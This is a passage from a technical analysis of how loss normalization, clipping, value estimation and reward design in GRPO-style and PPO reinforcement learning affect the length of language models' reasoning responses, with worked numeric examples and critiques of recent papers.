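Suppose the group has two right answers of 300 tokens each and two wrong ones of 100 and 900 tokens, with advantages of +1 and −1. Then $\sum A_iL_i$ is 600 − 1,000 = −400. The token-level push on $s$ is positive, so responses get shorter. For the sample-level loss, $\sum A_i/L_i$ is 2/300 − 1/100 − 1/900, or about −0.0044. This push is negative, so responses get longer. If the right and wrong answers trade places, both signs flip:

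| Right answers | Wrong answers | $\sum A_iL_i$ | $\sum A_i/L_i$ | Token-level loss | Sample-level loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300, 300 | 100, 900 | −400 | −0.0044 | Shorter | Longer |
| 100, 900 | 300, 300 | +400 | +0.0044 | Longer | Shorter |

Both losses lengthen responses when right answers are longer on average than wrong ones, but they use different averages. The token-level loss uses the ordinary mean, while the sample-level loss uses the harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average of $1/L$ and gives short responses more weight. For example, responses of 100 and 900 tokens have an ordinary mean of 500 and a harmonic mean of 180. Two 300-token responses have a mean of 300 either way, so they count as longer than the first pair only under the sample-level loss.

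This rule holds no matter how many answers in the group are right. The right answers' total advantage is always equal and opposite to the wrong answers' total, so the success rate changes the size of the push but not its direction.

The model can also reproduce both experiments:

| Pattern | Right answers | Wrong answers | Token-level loss | Sample-level loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like Ring-Zero | 100, 900 | 180, 180 | Longer | No change |
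| Like Dr. GRPO | 500, 500 | 100, 900 | No change | Longer |

In the group that resembles Ring-Zero, right answers have a higher arithmetic mean length than wrong ones, but the harmonic means are equal. This could happen early in zero RL if the model guesses some answers correctly in a line or two and gets others right by working them out at length. In the group that resembles Dr. GRPO, the arithmetic means are equal, but one short wrong answer lowers the harmonic mean for wrong answers.

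### What the stopping model leaves out

A real model usually stops after it has stated an answer, and it can learn to stop sooner in some kinds of text than in others. The stopping model has a single stopping probability, so its wrong answers cannot become longer while its right ones stay the same length. Liu and colleagues designed Dr. GRPO to prevent this kind of growth in wrong answers, and their explanation for it requires a policy that responds to signs of failure in its own text. The stopping model describes the opposite extreme, a policy that cannot tell a failing attempt from a successful one. Real training probably falls between the two.

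This difference also determines whether difficulty matters. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) predicts that division by length will lengthen responses on a hard training set until the model solves most of the questions. The prediction follows if wrong answers can lengthen separately from right ones. In the stopping model, a low success rate alone does not lengthen responses.

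The calculation covers only the first update on one question, before clipping has any effect. It also ignores what the tokens contain. If a longer strategy solves more problems, training will favour it under either loss, but the calculation represents this only as a difference in length between right and wrong answers.

The Ring-Zero comparison has other possible explanations, including the penalty in the first-stage loss for drifting from a reference model. This penalty adds up over tokens in the same way as the reward term. If the sample-level run divided only the reward term by length, the penalty would have become thousands of times stronger relative to the reward for responses of several thousand tokens, which could hold length flat by itself.

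*Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a case that fits the stopping model more directly. It trains a model to find objects in densely packed images, where a longer response lists more objects. Early in training, shorter responses were more likely to have a positive advantage. Dividing by length also gave their tokens larger updates, which the paper concludes pushes the model to list fewer objects. To correct this, it used Dr. GRPO's fixed divisor. However, the stopping model predicts shorter responses under either loss when right answers are shorter by both kinds of average, so removing the division by length would not remove all the pressure towards shorter responses.

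### How DAPO and GSPO average the loss

*DAPO* weights every token in a group equally, but it divides by the group's total length, so the weight still depends slightly on each response's length. Suppose 15 responses have 1,000 tokens each and a sixteenth can stop at 1,000 or continue to 10,000. If it continues, the total rises from 16,000 to 25,000, and the weight of each of its tokens falls by 36%. Under a sample-level loss, the weight would fall by 90%.

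Dividing by the group's total also changes how much different questions count. Ring-Zero's first-stage loss is a plain sum, and Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, so in both cases a question with long responses has more influence on the update. *DAPO*'s formula offsets this by dividing each group's sum by its own length. The choice can reverse the direction of the combined update. Suppose a batch has two questions with one right and one wrong answer each:

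| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer | $\sum A_iL_i$ (plain sum) | Divided by group length (DAPO) | $\sum A_i/L_i$ (sample-level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 | 300 | −100 | −0.20 | +0.0017 |
| Hard | 4,000 | 3,000 | +1,000 | +0.14 | −0.0001 |
| Both | | | +900 | −0.06 | +0.0016 |

Under all three methods, the easy question pushes towards shorter responses and the hard one towards longer ones. The methods differ in which question they weight more heavily. If the two questions share a stopping probability, the plain sum makes responses longer, while *DAPO*'s formula and the sample-level loss make them shorter. With a plain sum, growth on hard questions could therefore spread to easy ones. This would be less likely if the model could learn a separate length for each question.

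Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) has no visible division by length in its objective, but its gradient has one. Instead of GRPO's ratio for each token, GSPO uses one ratio for the whole response,

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(o_i \mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|},$$

where $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ is the policy that generated the batch. This is the geometric mean of the response's token ratios. GSPO multiplies it by the advantage, clips it and averages over the responses in the group. When the software differentiates $s_i$, the exponent comes down as a factor:

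$$\nabla_\theta s_i = s_i \cdot \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})$$

GSPO is therefore a sample-level method. In the first update on a batch, when every ratio is 1, its gradient is identical to standard GRPO's.

Papers that use the name "GRPO" do not always use the same loss. In *Cliff*, a method that locates the first mistake in each wrong response, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a formula for GRPO that divides by the total number of tokens in the group, as *DAPO* does, while Tang and colleagues refer to "GRPO with a token-level loss". *λ-GRPO* (2025) replaces the fixed weighting rules with a length preference learned during training. When two papers report opposite effects of "GRPO" on length, they may have used different losses.

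### The same division with opposite results

Liu and colleagues at Meituan compared GRPO and GSPO on Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that accepts images, and kept everything except the loss the same. Both methods divide by length, but responses grew longer with GRPO and steadily shorter with GSPO, so the division alone cannot determine whether responses grow or shrink.

The Meituan researchers attribute the difference to clipping. GSPO clips a whole response at once, so when its ratio passes the limit, every token in it stops contributing to the gradient. In their experiments, a wrong answer was clipped once its ratio fell only 0.2% below 1, and a right answer once its ratio rose only 0.25% above 1. Because the lower limit was tighter, more wrong answers were clipped, and right answers dominated the update. Dividing by length makes right answers shorter, so average response length fell.

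The stopping model supports this account. Under a sample-level loss, a right answer with an advantage of +1 contributes $1/L - u$ to the push towards stopping. If responses average 500 tokens, $u$ is 0.002, but $1/L$ averages about 0.0125 because short responses have large reciprocals. Right answers therefore push the model towards stopping even if they are no shorter than wrong ones. Wrong answers normally cancel this with an equal push the other way, but not if clipping has removed many of them. Under a token-level loss, the contribution is $1 - uL$, which averages zero, so removing wrong answers at random would not change the average length.

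To remove the division, the Meituan researchers multiplied each response's term in the GSPO objective by its length. They call the result Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization, or LUSPO. It keeps GSPO's ratio and its clipping but gives tokens in short and long responses the same basic weight. They trained two text models with each method and measured average response length on a validation set:

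| Model | Method | Average length (tokens) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | LUSPO | 3,940 | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | LUSPO | 11,014 | 83.6% | 76.3% |

Removing the division made responses 1.5 to 1.6 times as long. Dr. GRPO removes the same division from GRPO, but its responses grew less. The two results are compatible if the effect of the division depends on the lengths of right and wrong answers and on how many of each remain after clipping.

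LUSPO changes both the weight of each response in the update and how long the model's responses become, and either change could have raised accuracy. The Meituan researchers interpret the longer responses as a sign of greater ability, because they give the model more room to explore, but the results don't establish this. The image model's results suggest that longer responses were not essential to the improvement. With GSPO, its responses became much shorter, yet its average score on six benchmarks rose from 39.2 before training to 43.6. The score was 44.0 with GRPO, which lengthened responses, and 45.6 with LUSPO.

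The training data also affected response length. When the researchers trained the image model with GSPO on ViRL39K, a set of questions on science, charts and diagrams, responses got shorter. When they added DAPO-MATH-17K, a set of harder mathematics problems, while using the same loss, responses got longer. The added problems require more complex reasoning, so longer responses were probably more likely to be right.

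### The length gap between right and wrong answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, measured the difference in length between right and wrong answers during training. They show that, under a token-level loss, the relative weight of the two groups depends on their average lengths. With $k$ right answers in a group of $G$ and $N$ tokens in total, the objective is proportional to

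$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{N}\left(\bar{T}_+\,\bar{\delta}_+ - \bar{T}_-\,\bar{\delta}_-\right)$$

Here $\bar{T}_+$ and $\bar{T}_-$ are the average lengths of right and wrong answers, and $\bar{\delta}_+$ and $\bar{\delta}_-$ are the averages of their token terms before multiplication by the advantage. If right answers average 500 tokens and wrong ones 1,500, the update puts three times as much weight on discouraging wrong answers as on reinforcing right ones. A sample-level loss weights right and wrong answers equally, but reduces the weight of each token in a long response.

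Their method, Balanced Aggregation, averages over all tokens in the right answers and separately over all tokens in the wrong ones, then combines the two averages in proportion to the number of responses in each group. Right and wrong answers count equally overall, as with a sample-level loss, but all tokens within the right answers have the same weight, as do all tokens within the wrong ones.

In the stopping model, this gives a push on $s$ proportional to $1/\bar{T}_+ - 1/\bar{T}_-$. The method always changes length in the same direction as the token-level loss, because both compare the ordinary average lengths of right and wrong answers. If two right answers have 300 tokens each and two wrong ones have 100 and 900, the method makes responses shorter.

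Huang and colleagues also plotted the value of the loss for Qwen2.5-Math-7B during training. With the token-level loss it stayed well above zero, while with the other two methods it remained close to zero. In the first update on a batch, when all the ratios are 1, the token-level loss for a group equals

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i A_iL_i$$

This contains the same sum that sets the direction in the stopping model. A loss above zero means that wrong answers were longer on average, which is what Huang and colleagues found. In these runs, the token-level loss should have pushed the model towards shorter responses, the opposite of what happened in Ring-Zero. A positive loss reflects the response lengths and does not show a problem with the gradient.

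The main experiments concerned accuracy. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B for 500 steps on each of two sets of mathematics problems, with 16 responses per problem, and tested them on six mathematics and coding benchmarks. Each cell gives the highest average accuracy during training, followed by the accuracy at the end:

| Model | Training problems | Token-level | Sample-level | Balanced |
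|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO-17k | 35.95%, 33.64% | 35.78%, 34.46% | 36.34%, 34.24% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Polaris | 35.39%, 32.92% | 34.05%, 31.72% | 34.23%, 33.19% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | DAPO-17k | 48.76%, 43.60% | 49.47%, 44.81% | 49.28%, 46.95% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Polaris | 48.42%, 43.49% | 48.12%, 46.14% | 48.79%, 46.40% |

They conclude that the token-level loss suits Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the sample-level loss suits Qwen3-1.7B. Six of the eight comparisons between the two losses support this conclusion. The exceptions are the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO-17k and the highest accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B on Polaris. Balanced Aggregation had the best final accuracy in three of the four settings.

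Length statistics may explain this. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses varied more in length, which makes dividing by length more distorting, and the length gap between its right and wrong answers was generally smaller. Qwen3-1.7B's responses varied less in length, but its wrong answers were longer than its right ones by a wider margin, which skews the balance between them under a token-level loss. The explanation is reasonable, but two models cannot test it well, especially since they also differ in size, pretraining and response cap (2,048 tokens for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 8,192 for Qwen3-1.7B).

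### Unbiased or neutral to length

Huang and colleagues call the unequal weight of right and wrong answers a bias of the token-level loss, meaning that a response's length affects how much it counts. The Dr. GRPO paper uses "bias" to mean that the gradient is incorrect. By that definition, a loss that gives every token the same fixed weight is unbiased, because its average gradient points towards higher expected reward.

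Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Impossibility of Unbiased and Length-Invariant Policy Optimization with Outcome Rewards* that no length weighting can make policy optimization both unbiased and length-invariant. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, describes their subject as whether gradient correctness and length neutrality are compatible across different classes of policy. The result applies to outcome rewards and depends on explicit realizability assumptions about which policies a model can represent.

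The two requirements conflict unless all responses have the same length. Suppose a question has two correct responses, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, and the model can adjust the probability of each separately. Both earn the same reward, so a correct gradient must give their tokens the same weight, and the long response then has ten times the total weight of the short one. To give both responses equal total weight, the loss would have to divide by length, so that each token in the long response counted a tenth as much as each token in the short one.

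If a policy could produce only 500-token responses, there would be no conflict, because dividing by 500 would just rescale the update. Language models can produce responses of very different lengths, so this exception rarely matters in practice.

An unbiased gradient can also change length. In the stopping model, the token-level loss has the correct average gradient, and it changes length whenever right and wrong answers differ in average length. If longer responses are more likely to be right, a correct update should make responses longer. A loss that held length constant in that case would give up some expected reward.

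### When dividing by length lowers the success rate

A biased gradient can still improve a model, as long as it points roughly in the right direction. Schwab works out when it points the wrong way. In his main example, the policy chooses among three outcomes for a single request, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The update subtracts the average reward, 0.9, and divides by length:

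| Outcome | Probability | Length (steps) | Reward minus average | After dividing by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.1 | 100 | −0.9 | −0.009 |
| Short success | 0.1 | 1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Long success | 0.8 | 100 | +0.1 | +0.001 |

Before the division, the update favours both successes equally and discourages failure. After it, the short success has a hundred times the weight of the long one. The policy uses the softmax function to convert each outcome's separate score into a probability, so raising one outcome's probability lowers the combined probability of the others.

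The average update raises the score of the short success by 0.00901 per unit of step size. It lowers the score of failure by 0.00189 and that of the long success by 0.00712. Because the long success's score falls so much more than failure's, the probability of failure rises, at a rate of 0.00031. The probability of the short success rises at a rate of 0.00140, and that of the long success falls at a rate of 0.00171. The expected success rate therefore falls, even though the update penalises failure and reinforces both kinds of success. Without the division, a small step in the average direction would raise the success rate.

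Schwab shows that this reversal requires lengths to vary among the successes or among the failures. If all successes have one length and all failures have another, a sufficiently small step still raises the success rate. The stopping model has the same requirement, since its two losses can push in opposite directions only when lengths vary among the right answers or among the wrong ones.

The variation also has to be large. With the probabilities in the table, the long outcomes must be more than about 33 times as long as the short success. Schwab then checked 1,176 combinations of probabilities. None produced a reversal when the long outcomes had 10 steps or fewer. At 100 steps, 156 did, or about 13%. These proportions come from a grid of artificial policies, so they don't indicate how often the problem occurs in real training.

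The direction also depends on how changes in the model's weights affect its probabilities. A natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities. Schwab proves that it always avoids the reversal in this kind of task if the model can set every outcome's probability freely. A language model uses the same weights for all its responses, so it can't set each probability freely and the guarantee does not apply.

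Dividing by length can lower reward early in training but lead to a higher reward later, as Schwab found when he trained a small artificial policy with nine adjustable parameters. The policy could finish in one step or follow one of two longer branches of 50 to 150 steps, and he chose the starting probabilities to produce this reversal. The average reward began at 0.855. After 512 attempts, it had risen by 0.021 without the division and fallen by 0.004 with it. After 8,192 attempts, it was 0.955 without the division and 0.971 with it. Halving or doubling the step size gave the same pattern.

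## Would length grow even with an unbiased optimizer?

Removing the length bias from the loss does not stop all growth. In the Dr. GRPO experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, responses still got longer early in training, while the reward was rising. The first stage of Ring-Zero summed the loss over tokens without dividing by length, and responses lengthened throughout. Useful reasoning may explain some of this growth, but the reward and other parts of training can also lengthen responses.

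### A reward that puts no price on tokens

An outcome reward gives a correct answer the same score after 500 tokens as after 50,000. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, argue that this alone makes overthinking the best policy. In their model, a problem requires $K$ successful steps. At each point the policy can attempt a step, which succeeds with probability $p$. It can also idle, which stands for text such as repeated checks that makes no progress, or it can stop and answer. The reward is 1 if the policy has at least $K$ successes when it stops. If $n$ is the number of successes, $T$ the number of actions and $c$ a price per action, the objective is

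$$J = P(n \ge K) - c\,\mathbb{E}[T].$$

An outcome reward sets $c$ to zero. The theorem states that no policy with a finite expected stopping time is then optimal.

Zhai and colleagues start their proof with any policy whose expected length is finite. Such a policy makes only finitely many attempts, so there is some chance that they all fail. They then construct a second policy that copies the first but does not stop until it has $K$ successes. The second policy succeeds with certainty, so the first was not optimal.

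However, the second policy also has a finite expected length, because it needs at most $K/p$ extra attempts on average and can stop once it has its $K$ successes. Since it is also optimal, it contradicts the theorem as stated. The error is the claim that every policy of finite expected length has some chance of failing, which is false for a policy that can track its progress and stops only when it has succeeded.

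The argument does work for a policy that cannot tell whether its attempts have succeeded. Suppose a problem needs one success and each attempt has a 10% chance:

| Policy | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot see its progress, stops after 10 | 10 | 65.1% |
| Cannot see its progress, stops after 50 | 50 | 99.5% |
| Cannot see its progress, stops after 100 | 100 | 99.997% |
| Stops as soon as it succeeds | 10 on average | 100% |

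A policy that can't track its progress always gains by trying longer, so no finite length is best. If it can, it needs only ten attempts on average. Real models fall in between because they can partly tell whether an answer is right. On this reading, some of the length comes from uncertainty, and a model that got better at checking its answers could write less.

The theorem also concerns further attempts at the problem, whereas Zhai and colleagues use it to explain text that models write after they have enough to answer. In their model, a policy that succeeds and then idles for a thousand steps gets the same reward as one that stops at once. With an outcome reward, an unbiased gradient therefore does not push the policy toward or away from such padding on average.

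Training also may not reach the optimal policy, because the gain from each further attempt shrinks quickly. In the example, the 51st attempt adds about 0.05 percentage points to the success rate, or one extra success in roughly 1,900 rollouts, which sampling noise would easily hide. Median length stayed nearly flat in the runs by Yin and colleagues, including those with rewards that depended only on the answer. The theorem identifies a possible pressure towards longer responses, but that pressure can be too weak to matter.

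### Response caps and accuracy that falls with length

Zhai and colleagues note that the context window keeps real responses finite. A cap on response length doesn't penalize tokens up to the limit, but a response that exceeds it usually loses its whole reward because it has no final answer. A policy that has no signal of its progress should therefore use nearly all the available tokens, leaving only enough to state an answer.

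In Tang and colleagues' cap comparison, doubling the cap nearly doubled the average response length for a marginal gain in reward, which fits this prediction fairly well. If the reward doesn't penalize tokens, even a tiny gain justifies any number of them. With a penalty of one reward point per million tokens, 10,000 extra tokens would have to raise the success rate by at least one percentage point to be worth writing. Tang and colleagues also say that the model became more verbose on all problems alike, but the average could have risen as much if the model wrote far more on only the hard problems.

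The theorem also assumes that a model cannot lose progress. More reasoning can then only raise the chance of success, yet longer responses are often less accurate. Zhai and colleagues sampled 450 responses from each of four models on MATH-500 problems and sorted them by length into ten equal groups:

| Model | Accuracy in the best group (average length) | Accuracy in the longest group (average length) |
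|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.3% (246 words) | 44.4% (4,525 words) |
| QwQ-32B | 93.3% (972 words) | 73.3% (7,074 words) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91.1% (599 words) | 24.4% (4,727 words) |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 100.0% (652 words) | 84.4% (8,898 words) |

These figures do not refute the assumption, because hard problems produce both long responses and wrong answers. Zhai and colleagues also set a limit of 8,192 tokens, so some of the longest responses may have failed because they were cut off. The limit may not have worked the same way for every model, since 8,898 words would not normally fit in 8,192 tokens. A better test would compare success rates on the same problem when the model stops at different points.

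If a model can lose a right answer by continuing to reason, the best response length is finite even without a length penalty. Suppose again that each step has a 10% chance of finding the answer, but each later step has a 2% chance of losing it for good. A policy that cannot detect its progress does best to stop after 19 steps, when it has the right answer 68% of the time. By step 50, that falls to 45%. An unbiased optimizer would shorten responses that were longer than the best length.

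### How PPO treats wrong answers

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, trace length growth to the optimizer instead of the reward. They analyse PPO. Let $V(s_t)$ be the value model's prediction at token $t$ of the reward still to come, and let $r_t$ be the reward at that token, which is zero except at the end. PPO usually computes the advantage from the changes in these predictions:

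$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The setting $\lambda$ controls how strongly the final result affects earlier tokens. With the common value of 0.95, a token 100 places before the end receives only 0.6% of the prediction error at the last token.

Let $R$ be that surprise, the final reward minus the value model's prediction just before the end. If the predictions change little before then, the advantages in a long response add up to about $R/(1-\lambda)$, which is $20R$ when $\lambda = 0.95$. PPO software then divides this sum by the response length $T$, so the loss is about $-20R/T$. For a wrong answer with $R = -0.5$, the loss is about 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours longer responses when answers are wrong and shorter ones when they are right.

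A smaller loss does not by itself show which way an update pushes. The factor $1/T$ is the familiar division by length, and removing it leaves a second bias. Suppose a model has settled on a wrong answer and can stop at token 100 or go on to token 1,000, and the value model still predicts zero throughout. If the model stops, the stopping token has an advantage of −0.5. If it goes on, the end is 900 tokens away, so almost none of the penalty reaches the choice to continue. The update therefore discourages stopping much more than continuing, although both lead to the same wrong answer.

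This bias disappears when $\lambda = 1$. The intermediate predictions then cancel, and every token's advantage is the final reward minus the prediction at that token, so stopping and continuing are penalized equally. The bias also disappears if the value model learns to predict failure, because the final reward then matches the prediction. The analysis by Fatemi and colleagues assumes that a wrong answer always earns less reward than predicted, which requires a value model that still overestimates the reward.

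They nevertheless advise against $\lambda = 1$, because errors in the value model then build up along a long response and make training noisy. *DeepSeek-R1*, however, reports that in a comparison on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO with $\lambda = 0.95$ did considerably worse than GRPO, while PPO with $\lambda = 1$ came close to it. The choice of $\lambda$ therefore affects accuracy as well as length, and neither value is clearly better in general.

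### Problems the model never solves

Fatemi and colleagues tested their account on four olympiad problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, had failed on every attempt. They trained it further on these problems using PPO, with a limit of 20,000 tokens. The reward was −0.5 every time. Responses grew longer and the loss fell.

They take the close match between loss and length as direct evidence that minimising the loss drives the growth. But by their own formula, the loss of a wrong answer falls whenever responses get longer, so the match would appear whatever caused the growth. The growth itself is more informative, because it occurred without any reward for solving problems. No attempt succeeded, so training could not have reinforced better decompositions for leading to right answers.

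A training set with many such problems would compound the effect, because each failure makes the next attempt longer and no successes offset this. Fatemi and colleagues also suggest how accuracy can rise along with length in ordinary training. Repeated failure makes the model write more, some of the longer attempts happen to reach the right answer, and training then reinforces them. As in DeepSeek's account, responses get longer before strategies improve, but here repeated failure causes the growth.

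Hard problems do not lengthen responses under every algorithm. With GRPO, responses to these four problems quickly shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. When every answer in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero, which leaves only the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Fatemi and colleagues think responses shrank because shorter ones incur a smaller penalty. That depends on how the software combines the penalties on individual tokens, since an average over each response's tokens would not automatically grow with length.

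### Further training on solvable problems

If failure makes responses longer under PPO, success should make them shorter. Fatemi and colleagues first trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on three sets of four AIME problems. Its initial average accuracy on the sets was 37.5%, 25% and 16%. Responses got shorter as accuracy rose on each set, with both PPO and GRPO.

They then trained this model and a 7-billion-parameter one with PPO on just eight MATH problems of the highest difficulty level. The reward was 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for a response without an answer in the required box. It did not depend on length.

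| Benchmark | 1.5B: accuracy | 1.5B: tokens | 7B: accuracy | 7B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.2% to 81.0% | 4,842 to 1,965 | 92.9% to 90.3% | 3,718 to 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% to 30.0% | 12,104 to 6,752 | 53.3% to 51.7% | 10,510 to 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% to 69.4% | 7,847 to 2,936 | 89.4% to 88.1% | 5,674 to 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM (science questions) | 40.6% to 53.1% | 2,597 to 821 | 50.7% to 58.1% | 1,093 to 701 |

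Average response length fell by 54% in the smaller model and 40% in the larger one. Accuracy fell by one to three points on all three mathematics benchmarks, and overall average accuracy rose only because of the science questions, though Fatemi and colleagues describe accuracy as preserved or improved. They also chose checkpoints that had short responses and reasonable accuracy, which makes the result look somewhat better than it would with an ordinary stopping rule.

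Training with a reward that had no length penalty roughly halved the length of responses. This is hard to reconcile with the view that outcome rewards always lead to overthinking. The optimizer's bias towards short right answers may explain some of the reduction, but an unbiased update could have had the same effect. These models often fail by rambling. In a separate measurement on MATH500, the smaller model's wrong answers averaged 11,519 tokens and its right ones 3,518. If right attempts are also shorter than wrong attempts at the same problem, making right attempts more likely is enough to shorten responses.

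### Growth on problems already solved

Under GRPO, when every answer in a group is right, all the advantages are zero, so problems that the model always solves should have no direct effect on its length. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Anti-Length Shift* by tracking a fixed set of problems that every rollout solved at the start of training. Responses to these problems still got longer. Wu and colleagues trained without the drift penalty, so it could not have caused the growth.

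The gradient may not have stayed at zero for the whole run. If the success rate on a problem slips from 100% to 99%, about 28% of groups of 32 will contain at least one wrong answer, and those groups affect the model. But responses also lengthened on a test set of solved problems that the model never trained on, so training on other problems must have caused that growth.

Wu and colleagues attribute it to interference between hard and easy problems. The same weights produce the responses to both. If "wait" and "however" often come before a successful correction on hard problems, training makes these words more likely, and some of the increase carries over to problems where the model has nothing to correct. Each such word can then start a new passage. Suppose that after reaching an answer the model starts another 200-token passage with probability $q$, and faces the same choice again after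 each one. The expected extra text is $200q/(1-q)$ tokens:

| Probability of another passage | Expected extra tokens |
|---|---|
| 20% | 50 |
| 50% | 200 |
| 80% | 800 |

In their runs, counts of such words rose with length on both easy and hard problems, and more on the hard ones. As with DeepSeek's word count, longer text will contain more of these words anyway. The list is also broad and includes "so", "then" and "some". The counts are compatible with interference, but the growth on untrained problems is stronger evidence for it.

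The GRPO runs averaged the loss within each response, so the length bias may have helped lengthen responses to hard problems. The experiment shows that length can spread from some problems to others, which could also happen with an unbiased loss. Useful exploration on hard problems would be enough to start it, and longer answers to easy problems would then be a side effect of what the model learned on the hard ones.

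Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Ring-Zero and call it "length inertia". Responses to simple questions that the model answered correctly at the first attempt also grew during training. They again attribute this to the token-level loss, which they think teaches the model that writing more is a safer way to get reward. But the reward for a right answer was the same at any length. Wu and colleagues also saw growth on solved problems with a sample-level loss, so the growth does not require a token-level loss.

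Wu and colleagues' set of problems may be better evidence than Tang and colleagues', because it was fixed at the start. Tang and colleagues describe theirs as questions answered correctly at the first attempt within a batch. If they chose the questions anew for each batch, the set would have included harder ones as the model improved, which would also have raised the average length.

### Cutting off the longest correct responses

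Wu and colleagues designed a remedy, Dynamic Outlier Truncation, that acts only on groups in which all the answers are right. It computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the response lengths in the group and sets a limit of

$$\mu + 3\sigma.$$

If a response exceeds the limit by at least 32 tokens, the software cuts it there and scores it again. A truncated response has usually lost its final answer, so its reward drops from 1 to 0.

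Suppose 31 responses have 1,000 tokens and one has 5,000. The mean is 1,125 and the standard deviation is 696, so the limit, three standard deviations above the mean, is about 3,200 tokens. The long response loses its answer, and its advantage becomes −5.57, while each of the others gets +0.18. The group previously had no influence on training, but now it strongly discourages the long response. The method needs fairly large groups (Wu and colleagues used 32), because in a group of ten or fewer no response can be more than three standard deviations above the mean.

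The method truncated fewer than 0.5% of responses. Starting from the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the full recipe raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30.0% to 52.2% and reduced the average response from 15,498 tokens to 5,151. Without truncation, the same recipe reached 51.5% with 6,879 tokens, so truncation accounts for about a sixth of the shortening. Much of the rest may come from the training cap of 8,000 tokens, since the original model's AIME responses averaged nearly twice that.

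Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with a looser cap of 32,000 tokens, which shows the recipe's effect more clearly. Responses became 58% shorter on MATH-500 but only 20% shorter on AIME 2024, while accuracy rose slightly on both. One would expect this if much of the excess text was on problems the model could already solve.

Restricting the truncation to fully correct groups also mattered. When Wu and colleagues applied it to all groups with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, AIME accuracy fell to 47.8%, and responses were about as long as before. Stricter limits of one or two standard deviations made training collapse. Some of the text in long attempts on hard problems is evidently necessary, even if similar text on easy problems mostly isn't.

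### Drift penalties, clipping and format rules

*DeepSeek-R1* suggests that PPO's per-token penalty for drifting from a reference model may hold length down. Replacing the reference model regularly, as DeepSeek did, weakens any such effect because it resets the measured drift to zero.

Removing the penalty altogether can have worse consequences than long responses. When Tang and colleagues removed it in the first stage of training their 104-billion-parameter model, the reward eventually crashed. The probabilities their training software computed had drifted away from those computed by the software that generated the responses. A designer who removes the penalty to let responses grow may therefore need another way to keep training stable.

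Clipping can also affect length, because it limits how fast rare tokens can become common. Tang and colleagues compared GRPO with *DAPO* and with CISPO, a method that caps the ratio but lets every token contribute to the update. Both methods strengthen the updates to rare tokens, and in both runs reward and length rose faster than with GRPO. Words that begin a new line of reasoning are often rare in a base model, so looser clipping could help them become more common. However, *DAPO* also weights tokens differently from GRPO, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of clipping.

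A loose format rule can remove the only penalty for hitting a response cap, which is losing the reward. In the Ring-Zero experiment where responses filled up with garbled text, a rollout that had already given its answer could hit the cap and still earn its reward. The stricter rule restored the penalty by denying reward to responses that never stopped.

### Rewards that treat right and wrong answers differently

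Putting a price on length does not restrain all responses if only right answers pay it. Chen and Pang (2026), in *Residual Advantage*, trained Qwen3 base models with a cap of 12,000 tokens. A right answer earned the full reward up to 8,000 tokens and then lost it steadily:

$$\text{reward} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{12{,}000 - L}{4{,}000}\right)$$

where $L$ is the response length. A right answer at 10,000 tokens thus earned 0.5. Wrong answers earned zero at any length.

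Under GRPO, this length penalty can be severe on easy problems. Suppose seven of eight responses are right within 8,000 tokens and the eighth is right at 10,000. The first seven each get an advantage of +0.35 and the eighth gets −2.47, the same as if its answer were wrong. A right answer at 8,100 tokens would also get −2.47, although it loses only 2.5% of its reward, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences.

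The same rule has no effect on a problem the model cannot solve. A model that has found nothing after 8,000 tokens loses no reward by continuing, and a right answer at 11,000 would still earn 0.25. The model therefore has an incentive to continue until it can answer, and then to answer promptly. This may be sensible on problems it can almost solve, but when an attempt fails, the rule does not constrain what the model writes in the remaining space.

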